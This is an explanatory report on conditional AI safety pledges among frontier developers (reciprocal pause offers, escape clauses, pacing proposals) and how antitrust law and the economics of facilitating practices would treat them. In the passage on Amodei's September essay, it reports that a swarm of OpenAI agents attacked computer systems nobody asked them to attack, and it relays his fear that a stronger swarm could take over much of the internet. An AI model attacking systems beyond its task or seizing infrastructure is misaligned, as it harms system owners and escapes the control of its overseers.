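# Conditional safety commitments between AI developers and the antitrust law of facilitating practices

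## How antitrust law treats agreements between rivals

A conditional safety commitment is a promise by an AI developer whose terms depend on what rival developers do. Several frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, have made such promises. Some are reciprocal restraint pledges, in which a developer promises to slow down or pause if the others verifiably do so too. Others contain an escape clause that lets the developer relax its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without them. Because these promises concern how competitors will behave toward one another, they raise questions under antitrust law, which protects competition between firms and is usually called competition law outside the United States.

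In June 2026 Anthropic supported pausing AI development on the condition that several well-funded labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agreed to stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). To people worried about a race between labs, this is the obvious solution, because no lab wants to stop alone and be overtaken, but all of them might stop together if one proposed it first. An antitrust lawyer may see it differently. If a cement company announced that it would cut production as soon as its rivals did, the lawyer would call that the opening offer of a cartel, a group of rivals who agree to limit competition, usually to raise prices. A joint slowdown could both make AI safer and leave customers with less than competition would have given them.

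In economics and antitrust law, a facilitating practice is conduct that makes it easier for rivals to reach, monitor or enforce a less competitive outcome, with or without an agreement. The question is which features of a safety pledge make it resemble a facilitating practice, and what the legal consequences are if it does.

### Why Section 1 needs an agreement

The main American rule on dealings between rivals is Section 1 of the *Sherman Act*, which Congress passed in 1890. It outlaws every "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade among the states or with foreign nations. Read literally, this would ban many ordinary business deals. Two people who form a partnership, for example, restrain trade in a sense because they stop competing with each other. The Supreme Court therefore decided long ago that the Act prohibits only unreasonable restraints,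 as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, explains in its overview of the antitrust laws.

A contract, combination or conspiracy takes at least two parties, so a company that decides by itself to make less, charge more or delay a product does not violate Section 1, even if its customers suffer. (Section 2 separately restricts companies that monopolize a market or try to.) Competition consists of firms making their own decisions, and a court could hardly supervise how much each one produces. Section 1 applies when rivals replace their separate decisions with a joint one.

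In September 2026, subscribers sued four frontier developers over an alleged slowdown pact. They object to the companies agreeing to slow down, but not to each company slowing down on its own, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

The line between a unilateral act and an agreement is harder to draw when one company makes a promise that another has to accept. For example, OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI does. Felstead (2026) observes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that a promise merely to stop competing might count as a unilateral act. A promise to assist is more likely to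 involve an agreement, because the other project would presumably have to consent, and the charter says OpenAI would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements". Courts can also infer an unwritten agreement from what companies say and do.

### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Once a court finds an agreement, it has to decide how closely to examine it. Under the per se rule, courts condemn certain agreements without considering their effects or the reasons for them. If two cement makers agree on a price, they have broken the law, and they cannot defend themselves by showing that the price was fair. The FTC's overview gives price fixing, dividing up markets and rigging bids as the standard cases. Courts justify the rule by saying that, in their experience, such agreements so rarely do any good that a full inquiry each time would be wasted effort.

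Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their harms to competition against their benefits to it. If two drug makers pool their laboratories to develop a medicine that neither could develop alone, a court will examine the project's effects on prices, quality and innovation, and may well approve it.

The choice between the two standards often settles the case. Under the per se rule, a plaintiff who proves the agreement has proved the violation. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff usually has to show that the defendants have real power in some market and that the agreement harmed competition there, and the defendants can then try to justify it. Litigating these questions takes years and much expert testimony.

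The rule of reason also counts only some benefits. Cheaper or better products count, but it is doubtful that public safety does when achieving it reduces competition. One antitrust expert surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought that the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers* arguably rules out trading competition for safety. The Just Security article *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues for more cooperation between labs but concedes that safety justifications "do not fare well" even under this more lenient standard.

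The antitrust risk of joint safety work therefore ranges from fairly low to quite high. OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 evaluations of each other's publicly released models closely resembled the drug makers' shared laboratory, while a coordinated pause would be more like the cement makers' conduct. Felstead favors such cooperation and thinks a pause might be its most useful form, but accepts that a court could readily see one as an output restriction, an agreement between rivals to make, develop or sell less than they would in competition. Output restrictions are among the central examples of what Congress meant Section 1 to forbid.

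### Section 5 of the FTC Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair methods of competition". It covers all Sherman Act violations and some other conduct, including conduct that involves no agreement. In 2022 the FTC, then chaired by Lina Khan, issued a broad policy statement on Section 5. According to *FTC Chair Khan on the Enforcement Policy Regarding Unfair Methods of Competition*, Khan listed invitations to collude among the agency's past cases under Section 5 alone. An invitation to collude is an offer to a rival to restrain competition, whether or not the rival accepts. The 2022 statement also lists facilitating practices, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *FTC expands its interpretation of its competition enforcement mandate*. A safety pledge that no rival answered could thus escape Section 1 and still draw FTC scrutiny under Section 5. The U.S.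 Chamber of Commerce argues in *Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2026) that ambiguous criteria raise litigation risk and chill legitimate competition.

### Who can sue, and for what

The Justice Department can bring both civil and criminal cases. Every violation of the Sherman Act is technically a felony, but the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Statutes*, a chapter of its manual for federal prosecutors, reserves criminal prosecution for "naked" or per se unlawful restraints between competitors. A naked restraint is one that serves no legitimate joint project. An individual faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. A company faces a fine of up to $100 million or twice what the conspirators gained or their victims lost, whichever is greater. Only the FTC can bring cases under the FTC Act, and it has no criminal powers.

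Private parties and states can sue over antitrust violations, as can the federal government. Under the *Clayton Act* of 1914, anyone whose business or property is injured by an antitrust violation can sue for three times the loss (treble damages) plus a reasonable attorney's fee. Private plaintiffs can also ask for an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct. A state attorney general can sue for treble damages on behalf of the state's residents, and most states have their own antitrust statutes. If the federal government sues first and wins a final judgment, later plaintiffs can generally use it as prima facie evidence, meaning proof that stands unless the defendant rebuts it.

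Class actions make these rights practical to enforce. Suppose a court found that an unlawful slowdown had made a $20 monthly AI subscription worth $2 less for a year. Few subscribers would sue alone over $24, but a class of ten million would have lost $240 million, which trebling would raise to $720 million before legal fees. Each company in a conspiracy is liable for the whole amount. Under the Supreme Court's 1981 decision in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials*, a company that pays cannot use federal antitrust law to make its co-conspirators contribute.

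### The European counterpart

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is the EU's counterpart to Section 1 in the United States. Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between companies that restrict or distort competition, as well as "concerted practices", meaning coordination that falls short of an agreement. Article 101(3) exempts agreements whose efficiency gains make up for the restriction, provided that they meet several conditions. Instead of the two American standards, Article 101 distinguishes agreements whose object is to restrict competition from those that merely have that effect. Hua and Belfield (2021) explain in *AI & Antitrust* that these rules apply to any foreign company with customers in the EU, including American developers. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, and private claims can follow. In Britain, which has a closely similar rule, a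 claim against Mastercard on behalf of 46 million consumers sought £14 billion, although the European Commission decision it relied on had imposed no fine.

### Why the risk of a suit matters as much as the chance of losing

If the company's lawyers think it has a 95% chance of defeating the imaginary $720 million claim, its expected loss is still $36 million. Even if it wins, the company pays for years of defense, hands over its executives' emails and operates under uncertainty until the case ends. The benefit of a safer industry, meanwhile, goes mostly to the public. A careful lawyer can therefore believe that a joint safety project is lawful and still advise against it.

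Felstead argues that uncertainty can deter AI labs from safety collaborations, even if most would survive in court. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found a similar problem in cybersecurity, where some companies hesitated to share information about threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. The agencies announced that antitrust was no roadblock to legitimate sharing, but enough doubt remained that Congress wrote protection for such sharing into a statute the next year. According to Just Security, the doubt remained because an agency's statement of its enforcement views does not bind private plaintiffs or remove claims under state law.

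The best evidence that something similar is happening in AI is unusually specific testimony from Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, a body through which several large developers share safety information. Just Security quotes his testimony on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, and which American labs accuse Chinese competitors of doing on a large scale. Meserole testified that the Forum's members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to detect distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it at all.

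It is also testimony from an industry body with an interest in looser rules, and the Just Security article was written by people who had developed a legislative proposal on the subject. Much of the rest is hearsay from off-the-record meetings, where employees blame cautious in-house counsel. A company that would rather not cooperate has reason to blame its lawyers, and the Just Security article acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also keep the labs apart. Some lawyers think the fear is exaggerated. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that frontier developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. So the deterrent effect is probably real, but its size is unknown and may vary by company. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering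 certain safety conversations, OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the work could begin without one.

Enforcers have done little to reassure companies. In December 2024 the two federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. Companies can still ask for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in September 2026 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, as Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving a personal opinion, but a company's lawyers would still note it, along with how quickly subscribers sued. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs filed their lawsuit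 on September 18, six days after Amodei published his proposal and the heads of the other three developers publicly responded.

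## What AI developers have promised, and on what conditions

The antitrust risk of a safety promise depends partly on what the developer will do if its rivals do nothing. Under a unilateral commitment, it takes a precaution whatever they do. Under a reciprocal restraint pledge, it slows down only if they do too. Under an escape clause, it keeps its safeguards until a rival goes ahead without comparable ones. Developers and their employees have also called for joint action through an industry-wide arrangement that does not exist yet. Anthropic made all four kinds of statement in 2026.

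### Unilateral commitments

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set out levels of capability at which a model would become dangerous and the safeguards each level required. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic promised to hold it back until they were. With narrow exceptions, it would have to wait even if its competitors did not.

Anthropic gave up that promise in the third version of the policy, adopted in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reported. A commentary on the change, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agreed with another writer that Anthropic had "stopped pretending to have red lines at which they will unilaterally pause". The commentator thought Anthropic had probably been relying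 on its own case-by-case judgment already, and preferred that it retreat openly now rather than silently later.

A company can rewrite its own policy when it likes, so a unilateral commitment gives the public limited reassurance. That freedom also helps the company under Section 1, because it has made no agreement with anyone.

Anthropic has since made new unilateral commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. He wanted governments to require the same of other frontier developers, but did not wait for them to do so. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he added that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it came to believe that nobody could build it safely. The condition on that promise concerns Anthropic's own beliefs.

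Amodei still expects unilateral commitments to change what rivals do, through a process he calls a "race to the top." He describes how this works in recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. If he is right, rivals converge because they are competing for staff, without promising each other anything. But he is describing his own company, and he gives no figures for how often this has happened.

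### Escape clauses

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous capabilities the company tracks, such as helping with biological weapons, and the safeguards it requires before releasing a model with those capabilities. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI added a provision allowing it to lower its requirements for one of these capabilities if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards.

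The reasoning is about marginal risk, the extra danger that one more model adds. Suppose a rival's model will explain to anyone how to culture a dangerous pathogen. If OpenAI's model refuses, a determined user can go to the rival, so the refusal prevents less harm than it did before. OpenAI attached several conditions to lowering its safeguards. It must "rigorously confirm" that the rival has acted in this way, conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

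This clause lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards when a rival has weaker ones, but not as far as the rival has. OpenAI also has to monitor its rivals closely enough to rank their safeguards against its own. The clause does not involve a slowdown. A company that uses it competes harder, at least on convenience, and customers might get a less restrictive product sooner. The main worry is safety, because each developer may treat another's lapse as permission for its own.

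Anthropic's 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy makes the company's promise to delay development conditional on having a significant lead. If Anthropic is well ahead and the risks look serious, it should use the lead to wait. Without such a lead, the promise does not require a delay, on the theory that a less careful rival would overtake it. This works like an escape clause, except that a rival triggers it by catching up, whether or not that rival's safeguards are good.

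The promise depends on what counts as a significant lead, and Anthropic decides that. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". If a few months is not a significant lead, the promise will seldom apply. But Dave Karpf, a critic of the company who has doubted that the industry should police itself at all (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026), described Anthropic in September as the current winner of the race. An outsider would have trouble proving that Anthropic had enough of a lead to be bound.

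OpenAI's 2018 charter contains an older promise that depends on rivals' positions. OpenAI worried that the last stage before artificial general intelligence would become a race without time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building it first. The charter suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Anthropic's policy calls for a delay when the company is ahead. The charter applies when OpenAI is behind, and it is much more drastic because OpenAI would leave the race and use its resources to help a rival.

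### The reciprocal restraint pledge of June 2026

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems design and train their own successors. Anthropic wrote that its staff were shipping eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025. It did not think AI had reached full self-improvement, but warned that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" (quoted in Fortune). It wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development so that institutions and research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) could catch up. Scientific American quoted that passage in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

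Anthropic said it would expect to "slow down or temporarily pause" as long as the other leading developers did the same "in a verifiable manner". A Lawfare article described this as a market leader offering to halt work on its most lucrative products, provided that its competitors did the same. That describes the offer's structure fairly but makes the offer sound firmer than it is. Anthropic stated an expectation about its own behavior, set no date, and did not say how large a slowdown by others would be enough.

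For the pledge to take effect, labs in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and quite a lot else would have to be in place:

- Each lab would need a way of confirming that the others had really stopped.
- They would need agreed thresholds for what counts as too fast, to trigger the pause.
- Someone would need the authority to call the pause, and to settle disputes about whether a lab had complied.
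- They would also need a rule for lifting it, since a pause that nobody can end is a hard thing to sign up to.

The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that the mechanisms for verifying and calling a pause did not exist. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". The comparison fits because states also hesitate to disarm alone, but states negotiate arms treaties, while the parties to a pause would include private companies selling to the same customers. A pause would also need much of what a cartel needs: shared terms, a way to detect cheating and someone to settle disputes.

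The pledge has not so far obliged Anthropic to do anything, and it matters legally more for what could follow. Anthropic said it would convene discussions in the coming months with policymakers, researchers, civil-society groups and other AI companies. A meeting at which competitors work out the terms would raise different legal questions from a public statement of willingness.

Amodei's later essays make the pledge harder to interpret. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argued for a slower pace instead. The two positions are compatible if the June essay was only about keeping an option open for an emergency. But a rival that wanted to accept the June offer could reasonably ask whether it still stands.

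### Calls for joint action

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on technical methods and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Signatories came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, and included senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). By August 2, the letter had 1,324 signatories, according to Willison.

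The signatories wanted the tools for a slowdown to exist in case one became necessary, but they did not promise to slow down. They accepted the premise behind reciprocal pledges, described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), that no lab can ease off by itself without putting itself at a disadvantage.

The staff letter also had company support. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, as thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Two direct competitors therefore publicly backed the same text about the pace of their industry, but the text was a request to a government and did not specify how fast either company would go.

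Amodei went further in September. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them, but that an extra year or two would now be very useful. He gave two reasons for thinking the time had come. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

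By pacing he means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming it. He was explicit that this does not mean halting training or technical progress. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators access. This is the step to which Anthropic committed unilaterally.
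2. Frontier developers in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as verification allows.

The second step raises the antitrust problem. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. He also argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Coordination has a practical case because a developer that slows down alone may lose customers to a faster one. An antitrust enforcer would object to removing that risk, because it normally pushes companies to improve their products.

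The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favorably, according to Karpf, and subscribers sued within a week. By November, Amodei was describing the second step a little differently. In September, companies were to "coordinate to establish common safety standards" and limits on progress. In the November version, "democratic governments and industry work together to govern the pace of AI". He may have been summarizing, and the passage doesn't mention the lawsuit. But the new wording puts governments first, and the law treats an arrangement that a government directs differently from one that competitors set up themselves.

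### What Anthropic did on its own in November 2026

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, and Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

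*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists several other measures that Amodei announced. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. It will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei called the waiting period an experiment and said it may get longer.

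As stated, Anthropic's commitments to delay pretraining, hold back releases and observe the 14 days do not depend on what rivals such as OpenAI or Google do. Their conditions, such as better classifiers, concern Anthropic's own progress. This lowers the commitments' legal risk under Section 1.

The waiting period also depends partly on rivals, though less obviously. Anthropic is voluntarily observing a 14-day wait, but Amodei also proposed a law that would impose a similar wait on everyone, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The additional 46 to 76 days would therefore come only if Congress bound Anthropic's competitors too. Olle Häggström, who thinks AI companies should stop unilaterally, objects to this. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from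 the point where Anthropic loses control. A 14-day wait after each would gain 84 days. By the same arithmetic, the proposed legal wait would gain 360 to 540 days, so most of the benefit depends on binding rivals. Häggström admits that six generations is a guess, but the ratio between the two gains does not depend on it.

Amodei asked Congress to impose those extra days rather than offering rivals a bargain over them, and antitrust law treats the two very differently.

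It is uncertain how much the delay hurts Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. He also disclosed in a footnote that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up "some (but far from all) of the delay", as Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) reports. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading proves little, but the rise weakens the claim that slowing down alone is too damaging for any lab, if only for a slowdown measured in weeks.

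Outsiders also have little way of checking whether a developer has really paused. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might just have finished a round of pretraining and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. Embedded evaluators could give a better answer if their access includes the training schedule.

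Developers have said even less about what happens when one of them breaks a promise. For most of the commitments below, the only sanction is bad publicity.

| Promise | Condition | What it restrains | Means of checking | Consequence of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic hosts embedded evaluators (September 2026) | None | Nothing directly; it gives outsiders access | The evaluators' own reports | Bad publicity |
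| Anthropic delays pretraining (November 2026) | None on rivals; lasts until Anthropic is satisfied with its progress | Start of the next model's training | Embedded evaluators, if their access covers it | Bad publicity |
| Anthropic holds back general releases (November 2026) | None on rivals; lasts until misuse classifiers improve | Release of new frontier models | The public can see releases, but not easily judge the classifiers | Bad publicity |
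| Anthropic waits 14 days (November 2026) | None | Use of a new model in capabilities research | Embedded evaluators, if their access covers it | Bad publicity; Anthropic calls the wait an experiment |
| Anthropic slows or pauses if others do (June 2026) | Other developers at or near the frontier verifiably do the same | Pace of development | Nobody has built a system for it | Other labs would presumably resume |
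| Anthropic delays if ahead (February 2026) | Anthropic has a significant lead | Timing of development | Anthropic judges its own lead | Bad publicity; Anthropic can rewrite the policy |
| OpenAI keeps its safeguards, but may lower them (April 2025) | A rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Level of safeguards | OpenAI confirms the facts, announces the change and shares information | Bad publicity; OpenAI can rewrite the policy |
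| OpenAI stops competing and assists (2018) | A safety-conscious project comes close to artificial general intelligence first | Competition itself | Left to case-by-case agreements | Left to case-by-case agreements |
| Employees ask for tools to pace AI (July 2026) | The US government supports an international effort | Nothing yet | The tools would have to provide it | None, as the signatories promised no slowdown |
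| Amodei proposes coordinated pacing (September 2026) | Developers in democratic countries take part, with government support where the law requires it | Rate of capability growth | Embedded evaluators | Would depend on the agreement or law |

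## What economists mean by a facilitating practice

Labs that agreed to a pause would face the same temptation as members of a cartel, since each does best if the others hold back while it carries on. Economists have studied this temptation for decades, mostly in markets for products such as concrete and gasoline additives. Facilitating practices are practices that help rivals resist this temptation.

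In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) asked why firms in an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, do not always charge what a monopolist would, even though doing so would maximize their combined profit. He answered that collusion is difficult. The firms must agree on terms, and a single price rarely suits customers who differ in how much they buy and how urgently. Each firm can also earn more by secretly undercutting the agreed prices, so the others must detect these discounts and respond in a way that makes them unprofitable. Stigler thought detection was the hard part, because rivals would match any discount they knew about.

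Suppose rivals have a 1% chance of hearing about any one secret discount. If a firm offers the discount to 100 customers, the chance that rivals hear of at least one is 63%, and with 1,000 customers it is almost 100%. Stigler therefore expected collusion to work better against many small buyers than against a few large ones. He also expected it to work well against governments that open sealed bids in public, because competitors can then see the winning price.

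When a firm discounts secretly, its rivals have to infer the discount from their own sales. A firm that loses customers one week may have a cheating rival or may just be unlucky. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2016) points out that reacting too soon may start a costly price war over nothing, so the firm waits until its average sales over many weeks look worse than bad luck would explain. The more its sales normally vary, the longer it has to wait, and the cheater keeps the extra profit in the meantime.

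### When restraint pays

Economists now usually express this reasoning as a condition on a repeated game, in which the same firms face the same choice every period. A firm's profit per period is πC when all the firms collude, πD when it cheats and the others have not yet responded, and πN after they respond and everyone competes normally. The others take k periods to respond. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of a dollar earned one period from now.

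A firm that keeps to the bargain earns πC in every period, a stream worth πC/(1 − δ) today. A firm that cheats earns πD for k periods and πN in every period after that, which is worth [(1 − δ^k)πD + δ^k πN]/(1 − δ). Keeping the bargain is at least as good as cheating when the first amount is no smaller than the second, which simplifies to:

δ^k ≥ (πD − πC) / (πD − πN)

The top of the fraction is what a cheater gains in each period before its rivals respond, and the bottom is how far its profit falls when they do. Restraint is easier to sustain when firms care about the future (high δ), when rivals catch cheating quickly (low k), when cheating adds little profit, and when normal competition would leave the cheater much worse off.

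Suppose two firms sell an identical product that costs $6 a unit to make, and 100 customers each buy one unit a month from the cheaper firm. If both firms charge $10, they split the customers and earn $200 each a month. If one cheats by cutting its price to $9, it serves all 100 customers and earns $300 a month, while the other earns nothing. Once the other firm responds, competition drives the price down to cost and neither earns anything from then on. Cheating does not pay if the monthly discount factor, raised to the power of the number of months before the response, is at least (300 − 200)/(300 − 0), or one third. With a discount factor of 0.9, which is unrealistically low but keeps the numbers small, cheating does not pay if the response comes within ten months, but it does if the response takes eleven.

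Adding firms makes this much harder. If four firms share the 100 customers at $10, each earns only $100, while a firm that undercuts the rest still earns $300. The fraction rises to two thirds, and the other three have to respond within three months.

The condition also assumes that the firms never return to $10 after the price war. Richard Posner pointed out in 1969 that the easier it is to restore a high price, the less a firm risks by undercutting it. Cheating is therefore more attractive if the firms would soon return to $10.

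Getting to the high price is a separate difficulty. Suppose both firms charge $9 and earn $150 each. The first to raise its price to $10 loses every customer until the other follows. The other earns $300 a month for as long as it delays, so each would like the other to go first.

### Salop's definition

In *Practices That (Credibly) Facilitate Oligopoly Coordination* (1982, published as a book chapter in 1986), Salop defined facilitating practices as ways oligopolists change their payoffs to make a cooperative outcome easier to reach and keep. The cooperation is among sellers and is usually bad for buyers.

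Salop distinguished two ways in which a practice can have this effect. Exchanging information, as when sellers check price quotes with each other, shortens the time a cheater has before rivals respond, which lowers k in the condition above. The second way, which he called incentive management, changes the profits themselves. In his simplest example, two firms earn 100 each at the high price, and a firm that undercuts the other earns 140. Each firm then signs a contract with an outsider to pay a penalty of 50 if it makes a price cut that its rival does not match. Undercutting now earns 90, so neither firm wants to do it, even for one period and with no prospect of retaliation.

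A firm may adopt a facilitating practice alone, for reasons unrelated to its rivals, and the practice will still have its effect. Salop noted that intent makes no difference to the economic analysis but might matter in court, where it later turned out to matter a great deal.

### Promises to customers

Firms are unlikely to sign a contract with an outsider to pay a penalty for cutting prices, but they often make promises to their customers that have much the same effect. Salop analyzed two of these promises in detail.

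Under a meeting-competition clause, a seller promises to match any lower price that a competitor offers. Suppose one firm in the example charges $10 and has made this promise. If its rival cuts its price to $9, the first firm must charge $9 too, so its customers have no reason to leave. The rival keeps its own 50 customers but earns $150 instead of $200. Because the response is immediate, cheating is never profitable, however impatient the rival is.

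A price-matching clause deters a rival's price cut only if enough customers claim the match. If more than a third of the first firm's customers went to the rival without asking for a match, the rival's price cut would be profitable in its first month. The clause works best where buyers are few, well informed and motivated, as large industrial purchasers tend to be.

Many contracts use a weaker version, called meet-or-release, in which the seller must either match the lower offer or let the customer buy elsewhere. Its main effect is to inform the seller of rivals' discounts, because a customer who wants to use the clause must show the seller the competing offer. The customer has the best evidence of the discount, so the clause largely solves Stigler's problem of detection.

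A promise to match a rival's price also makes it safer to raise prices. Suppose both firms charge $9 and one raises its price to $10 while promising to match. Its customers still pay $9 until the other firm raises its price too, so the first firm loses nothing by going first and its rival has nothing to gain by waiting.

Under a most-favored-customer clause (also called a most-favored-nation clause), a seller promises a customer that nobody else will get a better price. If the clause is retroactive, a seller that cuts its price within a certain time must refund the difference to customers who have already bought. Salop's example was the sale of large steam-turbine generators, which electric utilities order many months before delivery. The Justice Department had alleged that such clauses helped General Electric and Westinghouse coordinate their prices, and in the 1970s a change to an existing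 court order barred the companies from using them.

The refund works as a fine for cutting prices, equal to the price cut times the number of orders still covered. Suppose one of the two firms charging $10 has promised refunds to the 50 customers who bought last month. It can still earn $300 by cutting its price to $9, but it owes $50 in refunds and ends up with $250. If the promise covers the last three months' customers, it owes $150 and ends up with $150, which is less than it would earn by keeping its price at $10.

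Such a clause also makes retaliation more expensive, because a firm that cuts its price in response owes refunds to its own customers. A firm can still gain from adopting one alone, as Cooper (1986) showed in *Most-Favored-Customer Pricing and Tacit Collusion*. In his model of two firms that set prices over time, at least one offers the clause in equilibrium, and both then charge more and earn more. Salop illustrated the result with a case in which only one firm makes the promise. Its profit rises from 70 to 80, while its rival's rises from 70 to 130. A clause may therefore still be harmful even if a firm adopted it alone and for its own benefit.

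The terms of a most-favored-customer clause matter, though. *Equilibrium Incentives for Most-Favored Customer Clauses in Oligopolistic Industry* analyzes contemporaneous clauses, which bar a seller from charging different customers different prices at the same time. In that model, a firm can be better off without the clause whatever its rivals do, so oligopolists will not necessarily adopt it to soften competition.

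According to Salop, buyers accept terms that keep prices high because each buyer gets all of the protection and bears only a small part of the cost. A utility with a refund clause is insured against paying too much, and its own contract hardly affects the general price level. Once every utility has the same clause, none gets a discount. A buyer that competes with other buyers may even like the clause, since it discourages the seller from giving those competitors a better deal.

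### Advance notice and the limits of best-price promises

Holt and Scheffman (1987) found in *Facilitating Practices* that contracts combining a most-favored-customer clause with a meet-or-release clause can hold prices up to the Cournot price, but not above it. This is the price that results when each rival decides how much to make and the market sets the price, and it lies between the competitive and monopoly prices.

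The two clauses stop the firms from taking each other's customers, but a firm can still profit by cutting its price to win new ones. Suppose buyers in the example now respond to price, so that the two firms together sell 100 units at $10 and 12.5 fewer for each extra dollar. A monopolist would charge $12. If both firms have the clauses and charge $11, each sells 43.75 units and earns $218.75. If one then cuts its price to $10, the other matches it and keeps its customers, but the lower price attracts 12.5 units of new demand, all of which go to the firm that cut first. That firm now earns $225, so the cut is profitable. At $10, which is the Cournot price here, a further cut is not. Cutting to $9 would again attract new demand, but it would reduce the firm's profit from $200 to $187.50.

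Best-price clauses can make a high price stable, but firms must first choose one, and advance notice can help them do so. *The Effects of Advance Notice and Best-Price Policies* (Holt and Scheffman 1985), an earlier version of the same work, describes how this typically happened in industries that sold identical products under contract. Customers have a right to 30 days' notice of a price increase. One producer announces a 10% increase a little more than 30 days ahead, and another announces 5% for the same date. Before the notice period begins, the first producer comes down to 5%, the second goes up to 10%, or they settle in between. Neither has yet sold anything at the new prices, so the first producer loses no money by announcing first.

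### Evidence from laboratories and from Danish concrete

Theory shows that these practices could raise prices. To test whether they do, economists have run experiments in which volunteers trade in artificial markets. The experimenter sets every seller's costs and so knows what the competitive price would be. In the survey *Antitrust*, the FTC economist Wellford (1993) reports that participants earn cash according to their trading profits and are usually students, but that business executives and professional traders have generally behaved in much the same way.

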